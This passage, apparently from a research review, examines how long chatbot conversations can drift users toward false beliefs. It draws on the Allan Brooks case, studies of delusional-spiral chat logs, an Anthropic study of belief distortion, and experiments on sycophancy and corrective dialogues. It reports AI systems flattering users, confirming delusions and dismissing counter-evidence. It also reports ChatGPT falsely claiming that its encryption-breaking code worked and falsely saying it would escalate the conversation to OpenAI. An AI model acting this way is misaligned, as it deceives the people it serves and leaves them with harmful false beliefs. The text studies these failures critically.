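Checking an independent source takes effort, whereas getting another agreeable reply takes almost none. Calling finance could take the manager half an hour, might be embarrassing, and would probably reveal that the past hour's work was wrong. Zheng and colleagues found signs that even a little extra effort can deter people from checking. In a pilot with 21 people, six found an error they could spot by comparing the answer with the requirements on the screen, but only one found an error that contradicted a linked source.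 In the main experiment, when participants said afterwards that they had suspected a problem without identifying it, they had still accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time. A vague doubt was evidently not enough to make them search for the error.

### How often people check

People seem to check AI answers less often than they say they do. Of the 180 participants in that experiment, 143 said that they always or often compared options and checked details when they used AI. But participants opened at least one source for only 46% of answers, or 37% if the assistant had asked them questions first. The difference between those two rates could be due to chance. Participants knew they were in a study and had been told to evaluate the answers, so they may have opened sources more often than they would in ordinary use.

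Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a model to look for signs of 11 behaviours in 9,830 ordinary multi-turn conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Users visibly checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%, and pointed out that it might be missing context in 20.3%, but they refined or built on earlier replies in 85.7%.

Users checked the AI's work less often when the conversation produced something, such as a document or a piece of code. They checked facts in 5.5% of these conversations, compared with 9.2% of the others, and pointed out missing context in 15.8%, compared with 21.0%. The manager's conversation was one of these, as it ended with a plan and a note to the design team. Anthropic suggests that users may check less because polished work looks finished, because they test it elsewhere, or because accuracy matters less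 for some of it.

The 8.7% figure therefore misses checks that leave no trace in the conversation, such as a manager silently opening the spreadsheet. The index also does not report how many of the visible checks used a source outside the conversation, so some may not have been grounding checks. The users were also probably more experienced with AI than most people.

Anthropic found that users questioned the model's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations in which they refined earlier replies, but in only 3.2% of those in which they didn't. This seems to contradict the idea that long conversations discourage doubt, and people who work through a problem may be more critical. But Anthropic recorded only whether a behaviour appeared at least once in a conversation, and longer conversations gave users more chances to question a reply. The figures therefore don't show whether users become more or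 less likely to question replies as a conversation goes on.

### Why asking the same conversation is a weak check

The easiest check is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure. The best-documented example of someone relying on this check is Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery. His case is extreme, but he was unusually persistent in asking for reassurance, and journalists and researchers have been able to read the whole conversation.

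Brooks told NPR, in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2026), that before May 2025 he used ChatGPT for everyday questions, such as whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by DT Next, describes what followed. After watching a video with his son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi. The discussion moved on to physics, ChatGPT called one of his remarks "incredibly insightful", and he and ChatGPT developed a theory in which numbers "emerge" over time. Over 21 days and about 300 hours, Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He came to think the theory could break the encryption that protects the world's payments.

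Brooks had not finished high school and was sceptical from the start. Eight hours after his question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". He went on to ask for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

The fifty reassurances were not independent pieces of evidence, because ChatGPT gave each one in a context full of its own earlier praise. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later used automated classifiers to analyse the transcript. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. Agreement that constant proves little, but a chatbot that backed down whenever someone asked "are you sure?" would be no better, because its doubts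 would not depend on the facts either.

Brooks also attempted stronger checks, but he learned the results from ChatGPT. He asked for proof, which led to the testable prediction that the theory would break a standard form of encryption. ChatGPT began by writing real programs. When these made little progress, it claimed success anyway, and Brooks lacked the expertise to notice. The mathematician Terence Tao, who examined the material for the newspaper, said it blurred the precise technical meanings of terms with their informal ones.

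Brooks also tried independent sources, writing to security experts and government agencies. Only one person replied, a mathematician at an American agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT said the others' silence showed how serious the findings were. By that reasoning, either a reply or silence would support the theory, so writing to experts could no longer expose an error. His best friend was no help, because he had learned about the theory from Brooks's screenshots and messages and soon became excited about it himself.

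Near the end of his conversation with ChatGPT, Brooks demanded that it report its own behaviour to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review" (quoted in Futurism). According to Fortune (2025), Adler found that this was false, so Brooks's request had not led to a check from outside the conversation.

Brooks finally exposed the error by describing the theory to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini rated the chance that it was true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He took this answer back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange.

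The journalists gave parts of the original conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 and asked each for the next reply. Wherever they joined the conversation, both responded much as ChatGPT had, encouraging Brooks and confirming his supposed breakthroughs, so Gemini was not simply a more sceptical chatbot. The newspaper concluded that Gemini had recognised the problem because it received the whole story at once, in a first message, instead of helping to build it. The test was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time, but it fits the evidence that accumulated context changes models' responses. Starting a new chat may therefore not remove that influence if the service remembers earlier chats, as ChatGPT did by default.

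It is debatable how closely Brooks's case resembles ordinary drift. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. ChatGPT has also changed since May 2025. In April 2026, 404 Media reported on a test in which researchers from New York and London sent messages from an invented delusional user to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models differed in how safely they responded, so some would probably have given Brooks better answers than others.

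Asking another chatbot would be less likely to expose the error in the manager's theory than in Brooks's claim. Gemini could reject Brooks's claim from general knowledge, because almost nobody breaks modern encryption with a new idea about numbers. But badly designed pages often lose customers, so a fresh chatbot would probably, and correctly, call the manager's theory plausible. Only the weekly figures could show that the theory was wrong.

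## What records of long conversations show

Brooks's conversation is a single case, and most of the other evidence comes from simulations or experiments that lasted minutes. Three studies from 2026 analysed large collections of real conversations. Two used almost the same logs, from people who said a chatbot had harmed them, and the third used conversations with Claude from a single week.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

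For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues gathered the chat logs of 19 people. Some had answered a survey about harm from chatbots, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One person's logs make up almost a third of the total. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

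One of these people believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, another that they had found a way to see into the future, and one died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. But several people in the group had begun with ordinary requests, such as career advice, ideas for inventions or help with a screenplay.

The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, and had the model Gemini 3 Flash apply them. It read each message together with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well a code fitted. A message received the code if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes. Six of the codes covered sycophancy, and on average more than 70% of chatbot messages showed at least one of them. (The paper's introduction says more than 80%.)

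The table gives the average rate for each of the six codes across the 19 people. Human raters also judged 20 messages per code as a check, and the last column shows how often most of them agreed with the model when it had applied the code.

| What the chatbot's message did | Share of chatbot messages | Raters agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
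| Claimed grand significance for the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Summarised what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Claimed a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Said that others admired the user | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |
| Explained away counter-evidence | 2.7% | no cases to check |

The coding looks moderately reliable overall. The human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.61, and the model agreed with their majority at 0.57, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Nearly all of the model's mistakes were applying a code when the majority had not. Across the 28 codes, it applied a code 299 times in the check, and the majority agreed with 183 of those. It missed only eight cases that the majority had found.

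The rates in the table are therefore probably too high, some by a lot. If the model was right about summaries and grand significance only a third of the time, as in the check, the true rates would be closer to 12% than to 36% or 37%. But nine and 13 messages are too few to correct the figures with any confidence, and the raters barely agreed on what counted as grand significance (0.17). The figure for praise is more reliable.

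Moore and colleagues also describe a common pattern, combining several codes, in which the chatbot rephrases the user's remark, extends it, and then says that it has large implications. In one reply, the chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The rephrasing shows that the chatbot has followed the user, which is successful conversational grounding, but the message gives no evidence for the claim about billions. Conversations also tended to continue longer after messages that claimed grand significance, although users who were already absorbed may have prompted more of those claims.

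The code for counter-evidence is most directly relevant to drift. In one example, a first test failed to produce a result that the user's theory predicted, and the chatbot said this only meant they were "still in Phase 1 of physical verification". Another user, discussing whether the AI was sentient, brought in articles and accounts from people they knew, and the chatbot dismissed this evidence.

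The rate of 2.7% is hard to interpret. Most of the raters found no example of the behaviour in any of the 20 messages they checked for it. The rate is also a share of all the chatbots' messages. The useful figure would be a share of the occasions when counter-evidence came up, but nobody counted those. If counter-evidence hardly ever came up, the chatbots could have dismissed nearly all of it and the rate would still be low.

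The study also has no comparison group. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, and they say many of their codes describe things chatbots also do in harmless conversations. They found praise in 65% of messages, but the manager's chatbot may have praised the manager just as often.

### Who influences whom

The rates can't show whether the chatbots changed what these people believed or only echoed it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to distinguish the two using almost the same logs (390,447 messages from 19 people). They used a single label for whether a message endorsed a delusion, meaning that it seemed to express real belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. Chatbots did this in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs.

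Their statistical model has four influences: the user on the chatbot, the chatbot on the user, and each of them on their own later messages. Each influence has a running total, z, which rises when the speaker exerting the influence endorses a delusion and then fades. Before each message from the speaker being influenced, the model updates the total:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

Here u is the number of endorsements since that speaker's previous turn. (For self-influence, u is 1 if their previous message was an endorsement and 0 if it wasn't.) The larger λ is, the faster the influence fades, and it halves every 0.69 ÷ λ turns. Two of these totals then predict whether the user's next message will endorse a delusion:

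log-odds of endorsement = α + β₁ × z (from the chatbot) + β₂ × z (from the user)

A matching equation predicts the chatbot's next message. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The constant α sets how often the speaker would endorse delusions if no one had recently endorsed any, and each β sets the strength of one influence. The model gives each of the 19 people their own α and β values.

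The table shows the average estimates. The two middle columns are calculated from those estimates and show how much a single endorsement multiplies the odds of another, first in the influenced speaker's next message and then in that speaker's third message. The last column shows how much each influence added to the log-odds, averaged over all the logs.

| Influence | β | Half-life (turns) | Odds, next message | Odds, third message | Average in the logs |
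|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.10 | 0.38 |
| User on own messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 | 1.09 |

Users influence the chatbot strongly but briefly. The 5.68 somewhat overstates this influence, which has already faded once by the time the chatbot replies. In a conversation with no recent endorsements of delusions, one from the user would raise the chance of another in the chatbot's next reply from about 7% to 21%. Hardly any of this effect remains by the third reply. The chatbot's influence on the user starts out weaker but fades more slowly, and it is the stronger of the two from the third turn on.

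The largest influence in the logs is that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. If its last ten replies all endorsed a delusion and the user's recent messages endorsed none, the average estimates give its next reply a 77% chance of endorsing one, compared with 7% in a new conversation. In the actual logs, this influence multiplied the odds of endorsement by more than seven in about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, while users' influence on themselves was that strong in about 3% of users' messages. The averages for the other three influences are too uncertain to rank.

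This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the process Yao described, in which a chatbot bases later inferences on its earlier ones. It also suggests a smaller role for sycophancy than most accounts do. Mehta and colleagues count only the user's and chatbot's influences on each other as sycophancy, and the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages outweighed both. If something similar happens in milder cases, the manager could have stopped praising the theory on the fifth turn and still received five more replies that assumed it was true.

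### Why prediction is not proof of cause

The researchers also fitted a version of the model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. This version predicted the users' messages much less well, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The chatbots' endorsements therefore "Granger-caused" the users' endorsements, meaning that knowing the chatbots' past endorsements improved predictions of the users' beyond what the users' own past allowed. This does not establish that the chatbots influenced the users, because something outside the model could produce the same result.

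A user who has stopped sleeping might become more convinced of a theory by the hour and first hint at it in a message too vague to be labeled an endorsement. If the chatbot picks up the hint and endorses the theory outright, and the user does the same in the next message, the chatbot's endorsement would help predict the user's. But the user might have said the same thing after a neutral reply.

The finding that the chatbot influences itself has a similar weakness. As long as a conversation stays on the subject of a faster-than-light engine, many replies will count as endorsements, whether or not each one makes the next more likely. The labelling may add to the apparent effect, because the labelling model was given the three previous messages along with the one it was labelling, and an obvious delusion in the earlier messages could have affected the label. In the check against human raters,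 about a quarter of the endorsements it found in chatbot messages and a third of those in user messages were wrong, but the statistical model treats every label as correct.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove causation. To settle the matter, researchers would have to deliberately encourage some people's delusions and not others', which would be unethical. They can run such experiments on milder beliefs, as they did with gun control and personal conflicts, but those conversations lasted a few turns, not thousands.

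Two other choices limit the model. It resets every influence to zero when a new conversation begins, although some services carry memories from one chat to the next. It also counts only endorsements, so it can't show what happened after a chatbot disagreed with or corrected a user.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Neither study can show how common such conversations are, because both included only people who had reported harm. The best available estimate comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the lead author also led the 2023 study of raters' preferences. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and people saw only the results.

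The study looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs about reality, their value judgements or their actions. Only the first risk concerns drift. A small model filtered out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left about 7% of the sample. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the risk in each as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating for beliefs meant, for example, that the chatbot had confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact while the user rarely pushed back.

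Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential. Actual distortion, where the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as acting on it, appeared in 0.048%, or about one in 2,100. The researchers looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential as well as severe, so the conversations with actual distortion are not a subset of those with severe potential.

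Both figures are less precise than they look. To test the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is good agreement for this kind of judgement, but small errors matter more when counting something so rare. If the procedure wrongly marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the 0.076% would be false alarms, and a test on 50 conversations could not reveal an error rate that low.

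Other errors would make the figures too low. In a separate test, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations it should have kept. A person who acts on a false belief may also never return to tell the chatbot, so Sharma and colleagues regard their estimate of actual distortion as a probable minimum.

### How validation worked

The researchers used a model to group and summarise what the chatbot and the users were doing in 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs. The most common mechanism was validating what the user already believed. The second was false precision, such as giving an exact probability for something nobody could know. The chatbot rarely made things up, which fits the simulations in which a chatbot misled people without telling them anything false.

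Users usually asked for validation, built on it when they got it, and seldom tested the belief. In most conversations, the distortion grew over time. In one severe group, users suspected that someone was watching them, and the chatbot answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. Users treated each confirmation as further proof. In another group, users who believed they had a cosmic mission often cited other chatbots' agreement as more evidence.

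A group with only moderate ratings is much closer to ordinary drift. These users wanted to know whether someone was attracted to them, and described glances, emoji and how long the person took to reply. The chatbot told them "100%" or wrote out what the other person was supposedly thinking. Like the rise in the manager's cancellations, each of these details also has a more mundane explanation. Asking the other person would have been a grounding check, but the chatbot generally didn't suggest it.

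The summaries are useful for examples, but the researchers noticed during development that some did not perfectly match the conversations. A model also used the summaries, not the conversations, to estimate how common each mechanism was, so the ranking of mechanisms is more reliable than any exact share would be.

### A rise over time, and users' approval

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion rose over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

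Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 came out shortly before the sharp increase, so the models may have become more likely to validate users. But the rise took several months, and a change in the models alone would probably have produced a sudden jump. People also began to discuss more personal subjects, where the risk is higher, but that can't be the whole explanation either, because the rates rose within those subjects too.

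The people giving ratings may have changed as well. As models made fewer plain mistakes, fewer users would have had reason to complain about faulty code or wrong facts, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the conversations that were rated. Users may also have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues do not choose between these explanations, and could not do so from their data.

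Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This was true even where they showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but not where they had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, for example by sending a message it had written and then regretting it. Unlike someone who regrets a message, someone who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know that anything went wrong, and may well think the conversation was a great help.

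The ratings don't prove that users prefer distortion, because each one applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. The result is still a warning for developers who train on such ratings. In a further test with 360 invented prompts, the researchers used a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest barely changed the share of risky ones.

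### What no log contains

None of these studies collected users' own ratings of their confidence, and the labels record only what a message says. A manager could write "so it was the redesign" on the third turn when 60% sure and again on the tenth when 95% sure. Both messages would count as a 1 in the model of four influences. A growing share of such messages might mean that the person is more convinced, or only that they are talking about the subject more. Asking users for a probability during the conversation would distinguish these possibilities, but it might also prompt them to reconsider.

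The studies also cannot count drift that never becomes dramatic. The manager had no harm to report and so would not have donated a log. In the sample of Claude conversations, the manager's conversation would probably have been rated "none" or "mild", because the theory was plausible and the chatbot invented nothing. The rating scheme also covers only false or doubtful beliefs, so it would miss drift towards a true one.

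Even a careful human reader would struggle to identify drift from a transcript alone. Suppose two managers have identical ten-turn conversations, but one of them opens the weekly figures halfway through and finds that they support the theory. Only the manager who didn't check has drifted, but the transcripts are the same. To estimate how often drift happens, researchers would need records of what people looked at outside the chat as well as what they typed into it. From the logs studied so far, they can't tell whether ordinary drift affects one conversation in a thousand or one in ten.

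## When conversation misleads and when it corrects

Researchers have tested some of the conditions that could make drift more or less likely. Most of the experiments measured how readily a model agrees with a user, which is easier to test than how sure the user becomes. For some conditions, there is only a correlation or a plausible argument. Chatbots have also talked people out of false beliefs, but in conversations quite unlike the manager's.

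### How quickly mistakes show

A programmer with a wrong theory about a bug will usually find out when the program crashes again, even if nobody planned a check, while someone with a wrong theory about why a friend stopped calling may never find out. The manager's case falls in between, because the weekly figures existed but somebody had to open them. Drift should therefore go further with theories about motives than about code. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied how quickly people learn they are wrong.

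Researchers have measured how readily models agree with users on different subjects. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It reported sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found more sycophancy in replies about personal conflicts than in replies about conflicts at work.

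These correlations fit the conjecture but have other explanations. For example, people who ask about a relationship may push harder for a particular answer. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found more sycophancy about hobbies and social relationships than about medicine and mental health. They suggest that models have stronger safeguards where the stakes are high. Speed of feedback would not explain that difference, because people can also take a long time to discover that they are wrong about an illness.

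### What the user knows

Quick feedback was not enough for the novices in an experiment by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), reported in *Invisible Saboteurs*. The researchers gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two faulty programs to repair, one that predicted people's income and one that predicted the quality of wine. Each contained four planted errors, and a built-in function showed how well the program performed.

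For each program, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong and rated their confidence in 12 statements about it. They then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with a chatbot's help, and rated their confidence again. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, and the order varied.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions identified the student's mistaken beliefs and passed them to the chatbot. Only the highly sycophantic version was instructed to be sycophantic. The other tended to correct the mistakes. When tested on open-ended questions that contained no misconception, the two did not differ significantly in accuracy.

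Students' programs were scored on a scale from 0% for the faulty program to 100% for a fully repaired one. Students averaged 49.3% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the more sycophantic one, and the lower score was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both to a similar degree, but they spent 47.4% of their time with the more sycophantic chatbot acting on replies that confirmed a mistake, compared with 3% with the less sycophantic one.

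One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem the program did not have, received code to fix it, and spent several turns trying to get that code to run. It failed immediately and obviously, but the student blamed the code instead of doubting the idea behind it. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

The less sycophantic chatbot improved students' initially wrong beliefs, while the sycophantic one left them roughly unchanged. On average, the sycophantic chatbot did not make students significantly surer of their misconceptions, so it failed to correct them but did not quite cause drift. Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. Some put the difference in replies down to how they had phrased their questions.

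The experiment shows that sycophancy can harm novices at a task like this one. It included no experts, so it can't show that knowledge protects people. Among these novices, scores on a short test of machine-learning knowledge did not predict whose beliefs ended up most accurate. Sycophancy seemed to do less damage to the beliefs of students who used chatbots heavily, but that is a tentative result from 24 people. It is still reasonable to guess that expertise helps, since an expert can recognise a bad answer without looking anything up.

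### How the user puts it

Claiming expertise seems to have little effect on whether a chatbot adopts a user's wrong opinion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions and added a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. Guessing among the four options would match the user's answer 25% of the time, so the opinion does not account for the full 63.7%. The rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor.

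Models agreed less when the same opinion began with "they believe". *BASIL* (2025) likewise found that a user's belief moved models' estimates further than a third party's did. Timing may matter too. Jain and colleagues cite a test by Fanous and colleagues in which models gave in more often when the user's view came in the first message, as the manager's suspicion did, than when it came after the model had answered.

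Dubois and colleagues directly compared how models reply to opinions and to questions. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into ten matching statements. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all of them. On a 15-point sycophancy scale, replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored higher by 24% of the scale. "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than "I believe", which drew more than a plain statement.

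Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since a bare question contains no opinion for a reply to agree with. But the lack of an opinion also makes questions safer. When Bo and colleagues piloted their experiment, requests such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" revealed so little of the student's beliefs that the sycophantic chatbot behaved much like the other chatbot.

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal choices, such as what to name a cat. Announcing a decision before the question ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") raised agreement by 24 points compared with the question alone, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

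Asking "Luna is the better choice, right?" instead of the plain question lowered agreement by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol, 32 in Claude Fable 5 and 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5, though some of the oldest models agreed slightly more. Yet every model that clearly resisted "right?" agreed at least as often after an announced decision as after the plain question. Both versions reveal the same preference, so Parikh concludes that these models respond to the form of the request. Training may have taught them to resist "right?" but not an announced decision.

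Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement by 27 points on average. This seems to contradict Dubois and colleagues' finding about certainty, but "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can also mean "might Luna be better?", and yes is a fair answer to that question for either name. The size and even the direction of the effect of "right?" also depended on how Parikh worded the neutral question. The result for the announced decision is more relevant to drift, because the manager treated the cause as settled in later messages.

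The evidence that phrasing changes models' replies is experimental. That it also changes how sure users become is an inference from those replies.

### A warm manner

Warmth could change what a model says or how readers take it. A 2025 study by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher, cited in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), reports that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues found that a warmer style made no difference to how right people felt they were. The two results are compatible, because training for warmth can alter the content of replies as well as their tone.

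Students in the experiment by Bo and colleagues disagreed about the chatbot's tone. Two found a friendly chatbot encouraging, while others treated eagerness as a warning sign, and one would "rather have the chatbot be rude". A user who relies on eagerness as a warning could fail to notice when a model agrees in a flat tone.

### Which model, and which version of it

*DelusionEval* tests whether newer or larger models are safer in the most harmful conversations. Moore and colleagues took 677 stretches of conversation, 589 of them unique, from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. These came from the same logs as the earlier studies of such spirals. For each user message, the model under test received the real conversation from the start of the stretch up to that message, at most 20 messages, and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours.

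The table gives the share of replies that showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion.

| Who wrote the reply | Share with delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original conversations | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |

The 86.2% rate is high because the researchers chose stretches of conversation in which the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and when it answered again, its rate fell to 50.3%. The lower rate is a fairer baseline for judging newer models.

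GPT-5.4 was a large improvement, but newer and larger models did not always do better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than its smaller sibling. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer lowered its rate by only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. In one Qwen model, the written reasoning often excused a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay. A low sycophancy score did not guarantee safety. The small model Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest score, but it discouraged users from harm in only 5.0% of relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

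The test was limited because each model continued a conversation that another chatbot had shaped, and no user reacted to what it wrote. The models also had no stored memory, and adding earlier messages from the same conversations made GPT-5.4 do worse.

The same model can behave differently depending on how people reach it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's website, which ordinary people use, with the API, which most researchers use for testing. The API lets software send messages to a model. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or pseudo-scientific ideas. Two research assistants graded each conversation.

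On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions, as ChatGPT-5, though ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply. Through the API, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as it did on the website, while ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat less.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from October 2025 with another project's results from August, using the same 14 opening prompts. ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, and roughly the reverse in October, under the same model name. The exact ratios are uncertain because each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations and the two graders agreed only moderately. Still, published test results may not apply to the chatbot a person uses two months later.

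How more recent models compare depends heavily on how sycophancy is measured. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* rated Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least sycophantic of the models it compared, and GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 among the most. In *FIGS* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna answered 400 mathematical and medical questions and then faced objections from the user. One grading model flagged 23.2% of the items as sycophantic and a newer one flagged 10.0%, although the answers were identical. Experiments show that the choice of model matters, but users can't rely on any single ranking to identify a safe one.

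### Conversations that correct

The best-known evidence that chatbots can correct beliefs comes from Costello and colleagues. They asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory, then had a chatbot respectfully argue against those particular reasons. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports that belief in the theories fell by 22% and that the reduction was durable. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the chatbot was told to persuade people without presenting counter-evidence.

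Rani and colleagues adapted this method to news in a partial replication that also tested whether people learned to spot false news on their own. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether headlines with photographs were real or fake. They discussed each item with a chatbot for up to nine exchanges and judged it again, then judged new items alone. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, could search the web, and had instructions to persuade people towards the correct answer.

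The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 points. People who had been wrong changed their answer in 81% of conversations, and people who had been right kept theirs in 99%.

The benefit did not carry over to new items. When people judged these alone after talking to the chatbot, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, mainly because they missed more of the fakes. Their accuracy at the start of a session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points over the same period, though that drop could be due to chance.

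Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the decline might also have happened in people who did the same task three times without it. Rani and colleagues mention fatigue as one possible cause. The results are stronger evidence that people gained no lasting skill than that the chatbot damaged the skill they had.

How the chatbot helped may matter. People whose chatbot more often asked guiding questions did better before receiving help (a correlation of 0.46), and people whose chatbot gave the answer at the start did worse (−0.31). The researchers looked at 21 such strategies, so some of the correlations could be due to chance. People who were better at the task may also have drawn different replies from the chatbot.

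The table sets these conversations beside those that misled people.

| Conversation | What the chatbot aimed to do | Information from outside the user's account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's (invented) | Help with the user's theory | None about the dates | Confidence rose from 55% to 90% |
| Bo and colleagues, sycophantic chatbot | Validate the user | A list of the user's mistakes | No significant improvement |
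| Bo and colleagues, other chatbot | Help with the task | A list of the user's mistakes | About half of the possible improvement |
| Costello and colleagues | Change a false belief | Facts against the user's reasons | Belief fell by 22% |
| Rani and colleagues | Lead the user to the right answer | Web search results | Accuracy rose by 21 points |

Two of the comparisons help separate the effect of the chatbot's goal from the effect of the evidence. Bo and colleagues built two chatbots that received the same information about the user's mistakes, but only the one without instructions to be sycophantic helped, so information is not enough if the chatbot's goal is to agree. In the follow-up to Costello and colleagues' work, the chatbot still tried to persuade people but no longer worked without the counter-evidence, which shows that a corrective goal is not enough either.

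Facts can also mislead people, as one-sided facts did in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. The corrective studies avoided this because the researchers had decided beforehand which claims were false. Nobody could do that for the manager's theory, and a chatbot told to argue that the redesign wasn't to blame would have argued just as hard if it had been.

### Whether it is reasonable to trust a model that is usually right

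The corrective studies also support a serious objection to worrying about drift: people who know less than a chatbot are often right to take its word. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, whichever answer is right. Its answer then has a likelihood ratio of 19, enough to justify raising someone's confidence from 50% to 95%. People trust doctors and encyclopaedias on similar grounds, without checking each claim.

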